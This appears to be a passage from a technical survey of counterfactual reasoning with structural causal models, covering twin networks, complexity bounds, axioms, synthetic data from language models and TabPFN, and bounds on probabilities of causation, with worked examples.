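A twin network also seems convenient for checking which facts in one world are informative about the other. The usual graphical test is d-separation, which says that two variables are independent given some others if those others block every path between them. For example, knowing the state of a common cause blocks the path through it.

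On a twin network, the test can miss independences. The crow is the only common cause of Bastet's and Oscar's whereabouts, so they are independent once we know whether the crow is in the yard. Forcing Bastet outside doesn't affect the crow, so the crow in the hypothetical copy is in the same state as the actual one, and knowing either should be enough. But the network has two nodes for the crow. If we condition on the hypothetical one, the path through the actual one remains open, so the test doesn't find the independence.

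*Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how to fix this. To build what they call an ancestral multi-world network, Correa and Bareinboim first drop from each variable any intervention that can't affect it, so that copies that must always be equal become a single node. They then keep only the variables in the question and their causes, in as many worlds as the question mentions. They prove that d-separation on this network finds all the independences that the causal graph implies. Building the network takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the number of different interventions. An earlier method by Shpitser and Pearl (2007) could require exponentially many graphs, and its completeness had only been conjectured.

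### Computational cost

Han, Chen and Darwiche prove in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) that, for a large family of exact algorithms, there is a limit to how much harder counterfactuals are to compute than the effects of interventions, even though counterfactuals involve two worlds at once.

These algorithms eliminate variables one by one, and their running time depends mainly on the largest group of variables they have to consider together. With the best order of elimination, the size of that group minus one is the treewidth of the network, $w$, and the running time is at most proportional to $n \cdot \exp(w)$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In a twin network, we can eliminate each variable together with its copy. A group of $w + 1$ variables then grows to at most $2(w + 1)$, so the twin network's treewidth is at most $2w + 1$.

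If an ordinary query takes n steps, a counterfactual therefore takes at most about n² steps. This means counterfactuals are tractable on any class of models where ordinary queries are. The increase can still be large in practice. For example, 11 binary variables have 2,048 combinations, while 22 have about 4.2 million. Han and colleagues also generated random networks with 50 to 300 variables, not counting the noise variable they then added for each endogenous one. The widths they obtained for the twin networks were always less than twice those of the originals, and often much less.

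Some questions involve more than two worlds. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, an engineer tests a small adding circuit. The outputs are correct with one input on and the other off, but they wrongly stay the same when both are off. The engineer then asks what the outputs would be with both inputs on. Answering this requires three copies of the circuit, one for each setting of the inputs, with the same logic gates working or faulty in every copy. If the original model has treewidth $w$, the combined network for $N$ worlds has treewidth at most $N(w + 1) - 1$.

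All these bounds apply to models with discrete variables and known functions and probabilities. Circuits are a good example, since engineers know what each gate should do and how often it fails.

### The axioms

Potential responses in an SCM all come from the same functions, so they can't take arbitrary values. David Galles and Judea Pearl identified three laws that these responses obey.

Effectiveness means that if we force a variable to take a value, it has that value. If we set Joe's homework to 2, his homework is 2.

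Composition means that forcing a variable to a value it would have had anyway makes no difference. In symbols, if $W_x(u) = w$ then $Y_{xw}(u) = Y_x(u)$. If we raise Joe's session time to 1.5, his homework rises to 1.5 and his score to 2.4. If we also set his homework to 1.5, his score is still 2.4. The consistency property from the first section is the special case with no first intervention.

Reversibility concerns feedback, and it holds when $Y_{xw}(u) = y$ and $W_{xy}(u) = w$ together imply $Y_x(u) = y$. Suppose a town buys 100 loaves a day when someone fixes the price of a loaf at £2, and the price settles at £2 when someone fixes the quantity at 100. Then the price is also £2 when nobody fixes either, because the two values satisfy both equations and the model has only one solution. Reversibility can fail without a unique solution. In the earlier loop of $x_1 := x_2$ and $x_2 := x_1$,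 fixing either variable at 0 or 1 gives the other the same value, so reversibility would require both variables to be 0 and 1 at once.

In an acyclic model, reversibility follows from composition and the absence of feedback, which means that at most one of $W$ and $Y$ can affect the other. If $W$ doesn't affect $Y$, forcing $W$ made no difference to $Y$. If $Y$ doesn't affect $W$, then $W$ would have been $w$ without being forced, and composition gives the result.

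These laws concern only the answers to counterfactual questions, so one can check them without inspecting any mechanism. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns them into tests for image generators.

Galles and Pearl proved in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for acyclic models: they hold in every such model, and every other general law follows from them. Both also hold in the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its condition is met. SCMs without feedback therefore impose no logical restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's, but SCMs with feedback do, because reversibility isn't a law of his theory.

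The completeness proof assumed a fixed, known causal order. It also used a formal language without "or" and "not", which some of the background axioms need. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2000) added them and gave complete sets of axioms for three classes of model: acyclic models, models whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, and all models.

For the acyclic class, Halpern replaced the fixed order with an axiom that forbids any chain of influence from returning to its start. The axiom has to cover longer chains as well as pairs of variables that affect each other, because a loop can run through three or more variables. For the widest class, the language also has to distinguish what is true in every solution of the equations from what is true in at least one.

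Halpern also studied how hard it is to decide whether any model fits a given set of counterfactual statements. For acyclic models the problem is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true.

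## How are artificial worlds built from scenarios and mechanisms?

The builder of an artificial world chooses a causal graph, gives each variable a mechanism, draws scenarios and runs them. Because the builder knows the noise in every scenario, they can rerun any scenario with one mechanism changed and record both outcomes. In the school model, the pupil with $u = (1, -0.5, 0.2)$ scored 0.9 and would have scored 1.7 with homework at level 2, but a real school could record only one of these scores.

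Because we wrote the equations that generate the data, we can check a statistical method's estimates against the true values. Suppose we give an analyst the homework levels and exam scores of several thousand simulated pupils, but not their session times. A straight line fitted to these data has a slope of about 0.75, which suggests that each unit of homework adds 0.75 to the score, but the true figure is 0.4. If we also provide the session times and the analyst includes them in the fit, the estimate for homework is about 0.4.

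Equations written by hand limit a world to relationships its builder can think of, so researchers have begun to generate the mechanisms with language models or at random.

### Mechanisms from a language model

Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, take the mechanisms from a pretrained language model and call the result a sequence-driven SCM. The user draws the graph and writes a short list of possible sentences for each variable. To generate a variable, the program joins the sentences already drawn for its parents, adds each candidate sentence in turn, and computes the language model's probability for the whole text. It then rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1:

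$$P(v \mid pa) = \frac{\mathcal{P}(pa \oplus v)}{\sum_{v'} \mathcal{P}(pa \oplus v')}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the language model's probability for a text and $\oplus$ joins two texts. The program then draws one sentence at random with these probabilities. The language model never receives text from variables that aren't parents, so variables with no arrow between them in the graph have no direct effect on each other.

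Their toy example has five variables: the speaker's name, a friend's name, the weather, whether the speaker goes to the gym or for a run outside, and whether the speaker's marathon time will improve. In the first of two graphs, the weather influences both the exercise and the marathon time. Suppose the program has drawn Charlie as the speaker, Alice as the friend, and cold weather. To choose the exercise, it gives GPT-2 the sentences about Charlie and the cold, followed by "I owe it to myself to go", and compares the probabilities of "to the gym" and "for a run outside". For the marathon time, it gives GPT-2 the sentences about Alice and the cold, but nothing about Charlie or the exercise.

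In the second graph, exercise and marathon time both influence the weather. This is absurd as a description of the world, but the program still generates data that fit it. Neither graph has an arrow from exercise to marathon time, so exercise has no effect on marathon time in either. Bynum and Cho drew 1,000 rows from each graph. Holding the weather constant shrank the correlation between exercise and marathon time in the first graph, where the weather is a common cause, and increased it in the second, where the weather is a common effect. Holding a common effect constant makes its causes informative about each other, just as knowing the sum of two dice lets us work out one from the other.

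All the mechanisms come from the same training text, which Bynum and Cho count as a common ancestor of every variable. But the trained model is the same for every row, so it can't by itself make two variables vary together within a data set.

To generate a counterfactual, the program sets the chosen variable to its new value and resamples everything downstream of it. It keeps the recorded values of all other variables, including the exogenous ones (the two names). Pearl's procedure would also keep the random number that picks a sentence from the list, because that number is noise too, but the program draws a new one.

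The program can therefore change an outcome even when the intervention changes nothing, as the network of tables did when its coin was tossed again. In the second graph, cold weather may turn sunny even though Charlie goes to the gym in both cases. Saving the random number behind each draw would prevent this, and some work on counterfactual text reuses or infers the sampling noise. Bynum and Cho chose their definition so that each question has one answer given the recorded values, and they leave other choices open.

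### The breast cancer benchmark

Their main benchmark, which describes breast cancer patients using 14 variables, avoids the problem. The first four variables, which are exogenous, are age, a medical condition, a medication and menopausal status. The next eight describe the tumour. The "treatment", the variable whose effect is being studied, is the tumour's level of the protein PD-L1, which is either low or high. The outcome is one of four therapy plans. Every variable has an arrow to every later one, so the language model's probabilities determine which of them matter.

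In their tests, Bynum and Cho used the log probability of the first therapy plan as the outcome, rather than the plan that was sampled. This log probability is a fixed function of the preceding text. Only the therapy plan is downstream of PD-L1, so the program can compute the outcome at both PD-L1 levels for the same patient without resampling anything.

Language models are sensitive to wording, so each variable has ten alternative phrasings. Bynum and Cho picked 50 random combinations of phrasings and used GPT-2 and Llama-3-8b to draw 20 data sets of 1,000 patients from each combination, for a total of one million patients per model. In one data set, patients with high PD-L1 have a lower average outcome than the others, although raising PD-L1 increases the outcome.

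The table gives the share of the variation in the true effects that the estimates explained ($R^2$) for the Llama-3-8b data. BART, which adds up many small decision trees, did best when all the variables were available. In the last column, the analyst couldn't use the four exogenous variables.

| Effect and method | All variables available | Four variables hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, simple comparison of groups | 0.51 | 0.51 |
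| Average effect, BART | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| Individual effects, BART | 0.92 | 0 or below |
| Individual effects, best method | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The figures for individual effects come from data sets of 10,000 patients. With 1,000 patients and all the variables, BART explained only 0.52 of the variation, so more data helped a great deal. But with the four variables hidden, it explained none of the variation at either size. Methods that gave a range for each patient did little better. With hidden variables, the narrow ranges often missed the true effect, and the ranges wide enough to contain it were too wide even for ranking the patients. Nobody could measure these errors in a hospital, because each patient's true effect is unknown there.

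### Planning an experiment with an SCM

An SCM can also be a plan for generating data by other means. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes a system that runs experiments on simulated people, using GPT-4 for every step that needs a language model. The researcher enters a scenario, such as "two people bargaining over a mug". GPT-4 then generates an outcome and some possible causes, and the system arranges them as an SCM.

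The SCM then determines the experiment's design. To estimate the effect of a cause, an experimenter has to vary it, so the system creates agents that differ in each of the causes in the model. It gives them no further personality or life story. Manning and colleagues contrast this with open-ended simulations of whole communities, where researchers have to search thousands of lines of text for patterns and guess afterwards what caused them.

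In the mug scenario, the outcome was whether the buyer and seller agreed on a deal. The causes were the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price, each with nine values from \$3 to \$25, and the seller's attachment to the mug, with five levels. The system ran one conversation for each of the $9 \times 9 \times 5 = 405$ combinations. After every statement, another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the conversation should continue, and no conversation could exceed twenty statements.

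Half the conversations ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the probability of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar in the seller's minimum price lowered it by 3.5. Each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5, although this last estimate was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.044$).

These estimates are averages over the values that the system happened to use. The budget covers the seller's minimum price in 45 of the 81 combinations of budget and minimum price. An extra dollar should make little difference to a buyer with \$25 facing a seller who would accept \$5, and a large difference to a buyer who is a dollar short. The system's default linear model can't represent this. Each conversation is also a separate draw, so the experiment estimates the effects of interventions but doesn't show how a particular conversation would have gone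 with a larger budget.

Because the system set the causes itself, Manning and colleagues could also estimate their effects on outcomes that weren't in the original plan. The buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected the length of the conversation. But when they also treated the deal as a cause of length, as someone with only the data might do, both effects became small and statistically insignificant. The deal is a result of the budget and the minimum price, so holding it constant distorts their estimated effects.

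Searching the data for the causal structure didn't work reliably either. In an experiment on bail hearings, the system set each defendant's number of previous convictions, and more convictions led to higher bail. A standard search algorithm, given only the data, found that convictions and bail were linked but not which one affected the other.

### Random worlds as training data

Artificial worlds can also train a predictor. TabPFN is a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from test results. It takes in a whole table in which some rows have the answer, and predicts the answers for the remaining rows without any further training. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it entirely on tables from random SCMs. Their program draws a table as follows:

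1. Draw the general settings, such as the number of rows and columns and the size of the graph.
2. Draw a random acyclic graph. Some graphs consist of separate pieces, so that some columns have nothing to do with the answer.
3. Give each arrow a random function: a small neural network with random weights, a random decision tree, or a rule that sorts values into categories. Add Gaussian noise at each arrow.
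4. For each row, draw noise for the variables without parents and pass it through the graph.
5. Pick some variables at random to be the columns of the table, and one to be the target.
6. Distort the result to look more like real data, for example by rounding values into bins or deleting some of them.

Many of the tables have unmeasured common causes because step 5 leaves some variables out. The target may be a cause of the other columns, an effect of them, or neither.

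The training program then hides the target in some rows and adjusts the network to predict it. Training ran for about two million steps with 64 tables each, or around 130 million tables, and took two weeks on eight graphics cards. A network that did this perfectly would give the prediction

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, S)\, p(S \mid D)\, dS,$$

where $D$ is the rows with known answers and $S$ is an SCM. In other words, it would average the predictions of all the SCMs that the program can draw, giving more weight to those that fit the table better.

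This task belongs to the observational layer because predicting the hidden values doesn't require interventions or counterfactuals. Hollmann and colleagues could have computed either in any of these SCMs. Others have since trained similar networks on causal questions. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* derives conditions that a collection of random SCMs must meet for that purpose.

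### Does the trained network retain causal structure?

Causal models produced all of TabPFN's training data, so the network might have learned something about causal structure without being trained on causal questions. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) investigates this by freezing TabPFN's weights and training a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the causal graph from TabPFN's internal activations. The paper tests the decoder on 500 synthetic data sets with 5 to 20 variables.

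The decoder beat several classical algorithms for inferring causal graphs. On one of two measures it came close to AVICI, a network built for the task. It worked best on activations from TabPFN's middle layers, and less well when TabPFN's weights were random or degraded. Its precision fell as the number of variables grew.

TabPFN's activations therefore contain information about causal structure, but the results don't depend on TabPFN alone. The decoder learned from data sets with known graphs, and its design affected the results about as much as TabPFN's weights did. Half the rows in each test data set also came from interventions, with labels showing which values the experimenters had set. Such rows reveal causal directions that often can't be determined from observational data.

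Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, tested whether TabPFN respects causal structure when it generates new rows. TabPFN generates each row one column at a time, in the order of the table, and each new value depends on all the earlier ones. Any order would give correct data if the conditional distributions were exact, but estimating them from a few rows introduces errors, which do the most damage when an effect comes before its causes.

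One of Tugnoli and colleagues' test models is $X_0 \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \leftarrow X_3$, with almost no noise so that errors are easy to detect. $X_0$ and $X_2$ are independent in this model, but their average correlation was −0.15 in the data TabPFN generated from 20 example rows in the original column order. With 500 rows, it was −0.03. Tugnoli and colleagues then supplied the true graph and made each variable depend only on its parents, which brought the correlation to within 0.005 of zero at both sizes.

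The true graph also helped preserve treatment effects. In the same model, with 20 rows, it reduced the median error in the effect from 1.23 to 0.19. Across seven test models and six sample sizes, it significantly reduced the error in 26 of 42 settings and increased it in 2. Graphs that a standard algorithm inferred from the data reduced the error in one setting and increased it in another. So although a decoder can extract some causal structure from TabPFN's activations, TabPFN's ordinary generation doesn't make up for a badly ordered table.

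### Do the mechanisms resemble reality?

The builder of an artificial world can answer counterfactual questions about it exactly, but the answers apply to the real world only if the mechanisms do too. Bynum and Cho didn't compare their simulated patients with real ones. One sample patient in their paper takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for high cholesterol. The effect of PD-L1 on the choice of one therapy plan, trastuzumab combined with pertuzumab, also differs between the two language models, so at most one of them can match what doctors do. Raising PD-L1 has no effect on average on the probability of choosing this plan in the GPT-2 worlds, but always increases it in the Llama-3-8b worlds.

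Bynum and Cho suggest using such comparisons to audit language models for misinformation or discrimination. This use requires only that the worlds reflect the models. The benchmark can expose a method that fails even when the data fit its assumptions, but a high score is weaker evidence that the method will work on hospital records.

Manning and colleagues checked one of their experiments against economic theory. Three simulated bidders, each with a private maximum budget between \$50 and \$350, competed for a piece of art in 343 auctions. In theory, the price in such an auction should end up at the second-highest budget. After the researchers removed 80 auctions that hit the twenty-statement limit before finishing, the simulated prices typically differed from the theoretical ones by about \$11 (root mean squared error). GPT-4 couldn't state the simulated prices this accurately when given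 descriptions of the auctions and asked directly, and its answers were typically off by about \$93.

The auction is an easy test of realism, though, because the price will end up near the second-highest budget as long as each bidder keeps bidding until they reach their limit. A bail hearing depends much more on how people behave, and Manning and colleagues had no theory to compare its results with. They acknowledge that the "fundamental jump from simulations to human subjects" remains.

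TabPFN has had much more testing on real data. Hollmann and colleagues tried it on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a successor that was also trained only on synthetic data. Its random SCMs can include changes over time and relationships between places. In a benchmark of 51 real data sets, the new model beat tuned versions of the leading tree-based methods more than 80% of the time.

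Random SCMs evidently produce many, but not all, of the patterns found in real tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to produce them all. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), some developers therefore add SCMs built from decision trees, and others add real tables.

A model can also predict accurately with the wrong causal structure, as the reversed school model showed, so these results don't tell us whether TabPFN could predict the effect of an action. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used three real data sets to test how well nine such models predict when circumstances change. In one, the models had to predict voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions. Accuracy generally fell, by up to 0.06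 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Loza and colleagues found no sign that training on real tables protected a model from this drop, but they wrongly count TabPFN and its successors among the models trained on real data, so their study can't settle whether it does.

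## How much of a counterfactual can data settle?

Anyone who knows an SCM can compute every counterfactual in it. Researchers who study patients or pupils usually have only data, and several SCMs may fit the data equally well. In an earlier section, three models fitted recovery rates of 40% and 70% but gave different numbers for how many patients the treatment would have cured. Such differences are almost unavoidable, but they have limits that we can often calculate.

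### A trial with a range of answers

Suppose doctors run a randomised trial of a treatment. They treat some patients ($X = 1$), leave the others untreated ($X = 0$) and record who recovers ($Y = 1$). The trial is large enough for us to ignore sampling error, and the results are

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) = 0.75, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 0)) = 0.25.$$

One patient went untreated and didn't recover. Would she have recovered with the treatment?

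As with the two cats, a patient's noise matters only because it determines which of four response functions she follows, so we can sort the patients into four types. Let $t$ be the share who recover either way.

| Response function | Untreated | Treated | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | $t$ |
| Always 1 | Recovers | Recovers | $t$ |
| Copy $X$ | Doesn't recover | Recovers | $0.75 - t$ |
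| Reverse $X$ | Recovers | Doesn't recover | $0.25 - t$ |

Treated patients in the trial recover if their type is "always 1" or "copy", so those two shares add up to 0.75. Untreated patients recover if their type is "always 1" or "reverse", so those two shares add up to 0.25. If $t$ is the share of "always 1", then the share of "copy" is $0.75 - t$ and the share of "reverse" is $0.25 - t$. All four shares add up to 1, so the share of "always 0" is also $t$. No share can be negative, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

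Our patient must be "always 0" or "copy". Together these types make up 0.75 of the population, and since the doctors assigned the treatment by lot, they make up the same share of the untreated group. She would have recovered if her type is "copy", which has probability

$$\frac{0.75 - t}{0.75}.$$

This is 1 if $t = 0$ and 2/3 if $t = 0.25$.

As in the earlier example, a larger trial can't narrow the range. Whatever $t$ is, a treated patient recovers with probability 0.75 and an untreated one with probability 0.25, so any set of results is equally probable under every value of $t$. Treating the same patient the next time she falls ill would help only if we could assume her type hadn't changed.

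We can determine the answer if we assume monotonicity, which means that the treatment never prevents a recovery. Nobody is then of the "reverse" type, so $t = 0.25$ and the answer is 2/3. This assumption is often doubtful in medicine, since an operation may kill someone who would have recovered without it.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl illustrate the problem with an example. Bob comes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know how likely Bob is to have come if Ann had. Suppose he misses her parties only when he is angry with her and does the opposite of what she does. If he were angry, he would have come tonight, so he isn't angry, and the answer is 100%. If he misses her parties only when he is ill, Balke and Pearl put the answer at 90%. The exact figure is 8/9, because his absence tonight makes it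 slightly more likely that he is ill.

These calculations assume that each person has a definite type. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl's approach assumes that one such deterministic model is true, even if we can't tell which. A semantics that leaves chance in the mechanisms gives a single answer for our patient, 0.75.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

We can plot the result of any such trial as a point in a square, with the recovery rate of treated patients, $p_1$, on one axis and that of untreated patients, $p_0$, on the other. By the same reasoning as before, $t$ can lie anywhere between $\max(0, p_1 + p_0 - 1)$ and $\min(p_1, p_0)$. These limits are equal only if one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, which puts the point on an edge of the square. The edges have no area, so a point chosen at random from the square will almost certainly not determine $t$.

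Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem generalises this to acyclic SCMs with any finite number of variables, each with finitely many values. It states that a higher layer almost never collapses to a lower one. For a given SCM, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every SCM that gives the same answers in the lower layer also gives the same answers in the higher one. If the counterfactual layer collapsed to the interventional layer, for example, experimental data would be enough to answer every counterfactual question about that SCM.

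"Almost never" here means with probability zero if we draw an SCM at random from any smooth distribution. The distribution is over a space in which two SCMs are the same point if they agree on all counterfactual probabilities. This space has finitely many dimensions because a finite list of numbers can encode those probabilities. The SCMs for which any layer collapses have a total volume of zero in it.

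Real systems aren't drawn at random, however, and some are exceptions. If $X$ is a coin flip and $Y := X$, experiments show that $Y$ always equals $X$, so every scenario must be of the "copy" type. Experiments also settle the counterfactuals of any other fully deterministic device. The theorem also allows data to settle some counterfactual questions without a collapse, which would require settling all of them.

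Bareinboim and colleagues separate seeing from doing by proving that for every SCM, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions. If some variables affect others in the original, we can build a model in which one hidden cause generates all the variables and none of them affects another. If no variable affects another in the original, we can add an effect that never shows up in the observations.

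In their example of a hidden effect, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two facts are statistically unrelated. The treatment may do nothing, but the same data could also come from a treatment that cures some patients. Suppose each patient's noise is a pair of fair coins. Patients take the treatment when the coins match, and recover when the first coin is heads. The treatment also cures anyone whose coins show tails and then heads. These patients never take it, because their coins don't match, so the data don't show the cure. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

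To show that experiments don't settle counterfactuals, we have to change an SCM's counterfactuals without changing the result of any experiment. One way is to take two scenarios in which a potential response has different values, and swap those values with some small probability. Suppose half of all patients always recover and the other half never do. We can change a few patients in the first group so that they recover only with treatment, and equally many in the second so that they recover only without it. The recovery rate is still one half with or without treatment, but the treatment now saves some patients and harms others.

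In the extreme case, the outcome copies the treatment for half the patients and reverses it for the other half. Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. The patient would certainly have died anyway in the original model, but would certainly have lived in the altered one. No experiment distinguishes the two models, since the treatment has no average effect in either.

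### Assumptions that no experiment can confirm

Whether a set has zero volume can depend on how one measures volume, and some statisticians prefer a definition of "negligible" that does not depend on this choice. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem that uses topology instead and also covers models with infinitely many variables.

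Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, using more and more data, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and never exceeds a fixed limit if it is false. The tests may use samples from every possible experiment. They prove that the experimental results that would settle all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which is too small to contain any verifiable hypothesis. So if an assumption is strong enough to let us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments and observations, we can't verify it. This holds even if we know the variables' order in time.

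The trial settles the counterfactual if the recovery rate without treatment is exactly 0. But even if none of a thousand untreated patients recovers, we can't rule out a recovery rate of one in a million.

The same example shows that the result is less damaging than it sounds. If 1% of untreated patients recover and 75% of treated ones do, $t$ is at most 0.01. The probability that an untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with treatment is then between 74.7% and 75.8%. We haven't shown that the data settle the answer exactly, but the width of the range matters much more, and this range is narrow enough for most purposes.

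### Bounds on the probabilities of causation

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, calculate the range for three counterfactual quantities:

- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a person would recover with the treatment and wouldn't recover without it.
- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that someone who was treated and recovered wouldn't have recovered without the treatment.
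- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that someone who went untreated and didn't recover would have recovered with the treatment.

The PNS is the share of the "copy" type. Writing $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the two recovery rates as before, an experiment gives the bounds

$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \ \le\ \text{PNS}\ \le\ \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0).$$

In our trial, the PNS is between 0.5 and 0.75. Our question about the patient concerned the PS. When treatment is assigned at random, the PS is the PNS divided by 0.75, so it is again between 2/3 and 1.

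Tian and Pearl find such bounds by treating the share of each type among the treated and the untreated as eight unknowns. The data impose linear equations on these unknowns, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity that satisfy them. The bounds are sharp, meaning that some SCM consistent with the data attains each end of the range, so only further assumptions or data can narrow them.

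Courts have used a related calculation to decide whether an exposure, such as a chemical, caused a person's disease. Many require that the exposure at least doubles the risk. If nothing confounds the relationship, the PN is at least $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. A ratio above 2 therefore makes it more probable than not that the exposure was necessary for the disease. But $1 - 1/RR$ is only a lower bound, so the rule can reject valid claims. If the risk is 40% with the exposure and 25% without it, the ratio is 1.6, yet the PN could be anything from 37.5% to 100%.

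Combining experimental and observational data can greatly narrow the bounds. In a trial under the drug model from the first section, 25% of patients would survive with the drug and 40% without it. Under the doctors' usual prescribing, 21.5% of all patients take the drug and survive, 7.5% take it and die, 22.7% survive without it, and 48.3% die without it. The table applies Tian and Pearl's formulas to these figures.

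| Quantity | Trial only | Observation only | Both | True value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNS: all patients who survive only with the drug | 0–25% | 0–69.8% | 4.2–15.2% | 7.5% |
| PN: treated survivors who would have died without it | 0–100% | 0–100% | 19.5–54.4% | 30% |
| PS: untreated dead who would have survived with it | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–7.2% | 2.2% |

Neither source of data limits the PN or the PS by itself, but together they limit the PS to at most 7.2%. If everyone took the drug, 25% of all patients would survive. Patients who do take it and survive already make up 21.5% of all patients, so those who died untreated but would have survived with the drug can make up at most the remaining 3.5%. Patients who died untreated make up 48.3% of all patients, and 3.5 is 7.2% of 48.3.

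The lower bound on the PN is more surprising, because the drug reduces survival on average. Without the drug, 40% of patients would survive, but 44.2% survive when doctors prescribe it as they do. The drug must therefore have saved at least 4.2% of patients, who make up 19.5% of the treated survivors.

The same comparison tests monotonicity. If the drug never harmed anyone, survival under usual prescribing would have to lie between survival with no drug and an equal or higher figure with the drug for everyone. That is impossible here, because survival is 40% with no drug and 25% with the drug for everyone. If the drug never helped anyone, survival under usual prescribing would have to lie between 25% and 40%, but it is 44.2%. So the drug must help some patients and harm others. Data can therefore refute monotonicity, though they can't in general confirm it. Tian and Pearl point out that a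 failed test may also mean that the trial recruited a different kind of patient.

Measuring more about each patient can also help, as Kuroki showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012). Suppose half the patients in our 0.75 and 0.25 trial carry a certain gene. All carriers recover with treatment and half do without it. Among the others, half recover with treatment and none without it. The "reverse" type recovers only without treatment, so no patient in either group can be of that type. The answer for our patient is therefore 2/3, without assuming monotonicity. If we know whether she carries the gene, the answer is 1 if she does and 1/2 if she doesn't. Some measurements don't narrow the overall range. If all carriers recovered with treatment and none without it, while the recovery rate among the others was 1/2 with or without treatment, the range would still be 2/3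 to 1.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds for researchers who know only part of the causal graph. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for treatments and outcomes with more than two values. Earlier formulas for this case gave bounds that were valid but wider than necessary. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that the new formulas are sharp for any number of values.

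### Counterfactuals that an experiment can reach

We can measure a definite value for some counterfactual quantities, such as the chance that untreated patients would have survived with the drug, whether or not they survived without it. In the drug model, this chance follows from the counting argument. Untreated patients whom the drug would save make up 3.5% of all patients, and 71% of all patients went untreated, so the drug would save 4.9% of the untreated. The PS is harder to determine because it also uses the information that the patient died.

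With more than two options, subtraction no longer works. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a casino with three slot machines. The casino predicts from each customer's mood which machine they will choose, then gives that machine an average payout, one of the others a higher payout and the third a lower one. Customers win 40% of the time on the machine they choose, and they would also win 40% of the time on each machine if an experimenter assigned machines at random. The choice of machine still matters, because customers who choose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0, and customers who choose machine 1 would have won only 20% of the time on it.

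An experimenter could discover this by asking customers which machine they want before assigning one at random. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, call this kind of procedure counterfactual randomisation and study which assumptions it makes testable. A gambler who knew the pattern could use it to win 60% of the time. But no randomised experiment can measure the PNS, because it depends on one person's outcomes under two treatments at once.

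The casino also shows that a causal graph can contain information that ordinary experiments don't provide. A graph with a single arrow from the choice of machine to winning, and no hidden common cause, implies that the people who choose machine 2 would do as well on machine 0 as anyone else. This is false in the casino, even though all its observational and ordinary experimental results are consistent with that graph.

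### Fitting neural networks to the data

Xia and colleagues (2021) define neural causal models as SCMs made of feedforward networks and uniform noise. These models are flexible enough to match the true SCM in all three layers, but that doesn't guarantee that they will learn it, however much data they are given.

However, Xia and colleagues also proved that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies to neural causal models. For almost every true SCM, some neural causal models fit the observational data perfectly but give wrong answers about interventions, and some fit every experiment but give wrong counterfactuals. In our trial, a network could represent any value of $t$ from 0 to 0.25. The value it learned would depend on things unrelated to the patients, such as the initial weights. The network would then give a single, precise answer about our patient, and we could not tell from the quality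 of its fit that other answers were just as good.

The researcher therefore has to add assumptions, which in this work take the form of a causal graph. Each network receives only the parents of its variable, and variables with a hidden common cause share a noise input. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim proved that these restricted models can still express every counterfactual distribution that any SCM with the same graph can produce. The models also satisfy all the equality constraints the graph implies, including counterfactual ones like the one the casino violates.

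A question is therefore identifiable among neural causal models with a given graph exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with that graph. If it is identifiable, any neural causal model that has the graph and fits the data perfectly gives the right answer, even if its functions and noise are very different from the real ones. If it isn't, the model's answer may be unrelated to the true one.

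### Testing whether the answer is unique

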